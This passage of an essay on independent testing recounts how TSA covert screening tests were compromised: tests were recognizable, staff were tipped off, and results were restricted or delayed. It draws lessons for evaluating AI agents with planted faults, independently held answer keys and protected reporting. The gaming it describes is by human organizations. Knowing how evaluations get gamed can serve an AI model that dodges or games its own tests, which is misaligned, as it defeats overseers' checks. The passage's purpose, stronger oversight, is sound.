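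The problem persisted after the TSA set up a testing team at its headquarters. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) found that local testers recorded higher detection rates at checkpoints than the headquarters team in three consecutive half-years. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said that colleagues recognized the bag because testers always used the same one. Screeners passed every local test that GAO's staff watched and failed many of those run by headquarters. Yet the TSA was reporting the local results to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

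The headquarters testers had more training than the local teams as well as more independence, and the local teams built their own test items. Outside testers can also lose the element of surprise. Defense Daily reported that TSA officials had alerted field staff to covert tests by the inspector general of their parent department and had passed on a description of one tester.

At an AI company, the people who build the agent know best how it fails, so they should suggest faults to plant. Someone who doesn't report to them should choose which ones to use, keep the answer key and, before the test begins, write down the rules for excluding results. An outside evaluator or an internal audit team that answers to the board could do this work. The head of the product should not be able to delay or edit the findings.

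The tester also needs a way to get results to people who can act on them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (2026) describes an undercover audit of airport checkpoints that raised serious concerns about screening. The Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. The auditors were independent, but they couldn't discuss the problem with the agency that had to fix it. Nearly five months after the inspector general issued the report, the TSA had not sent the required response.
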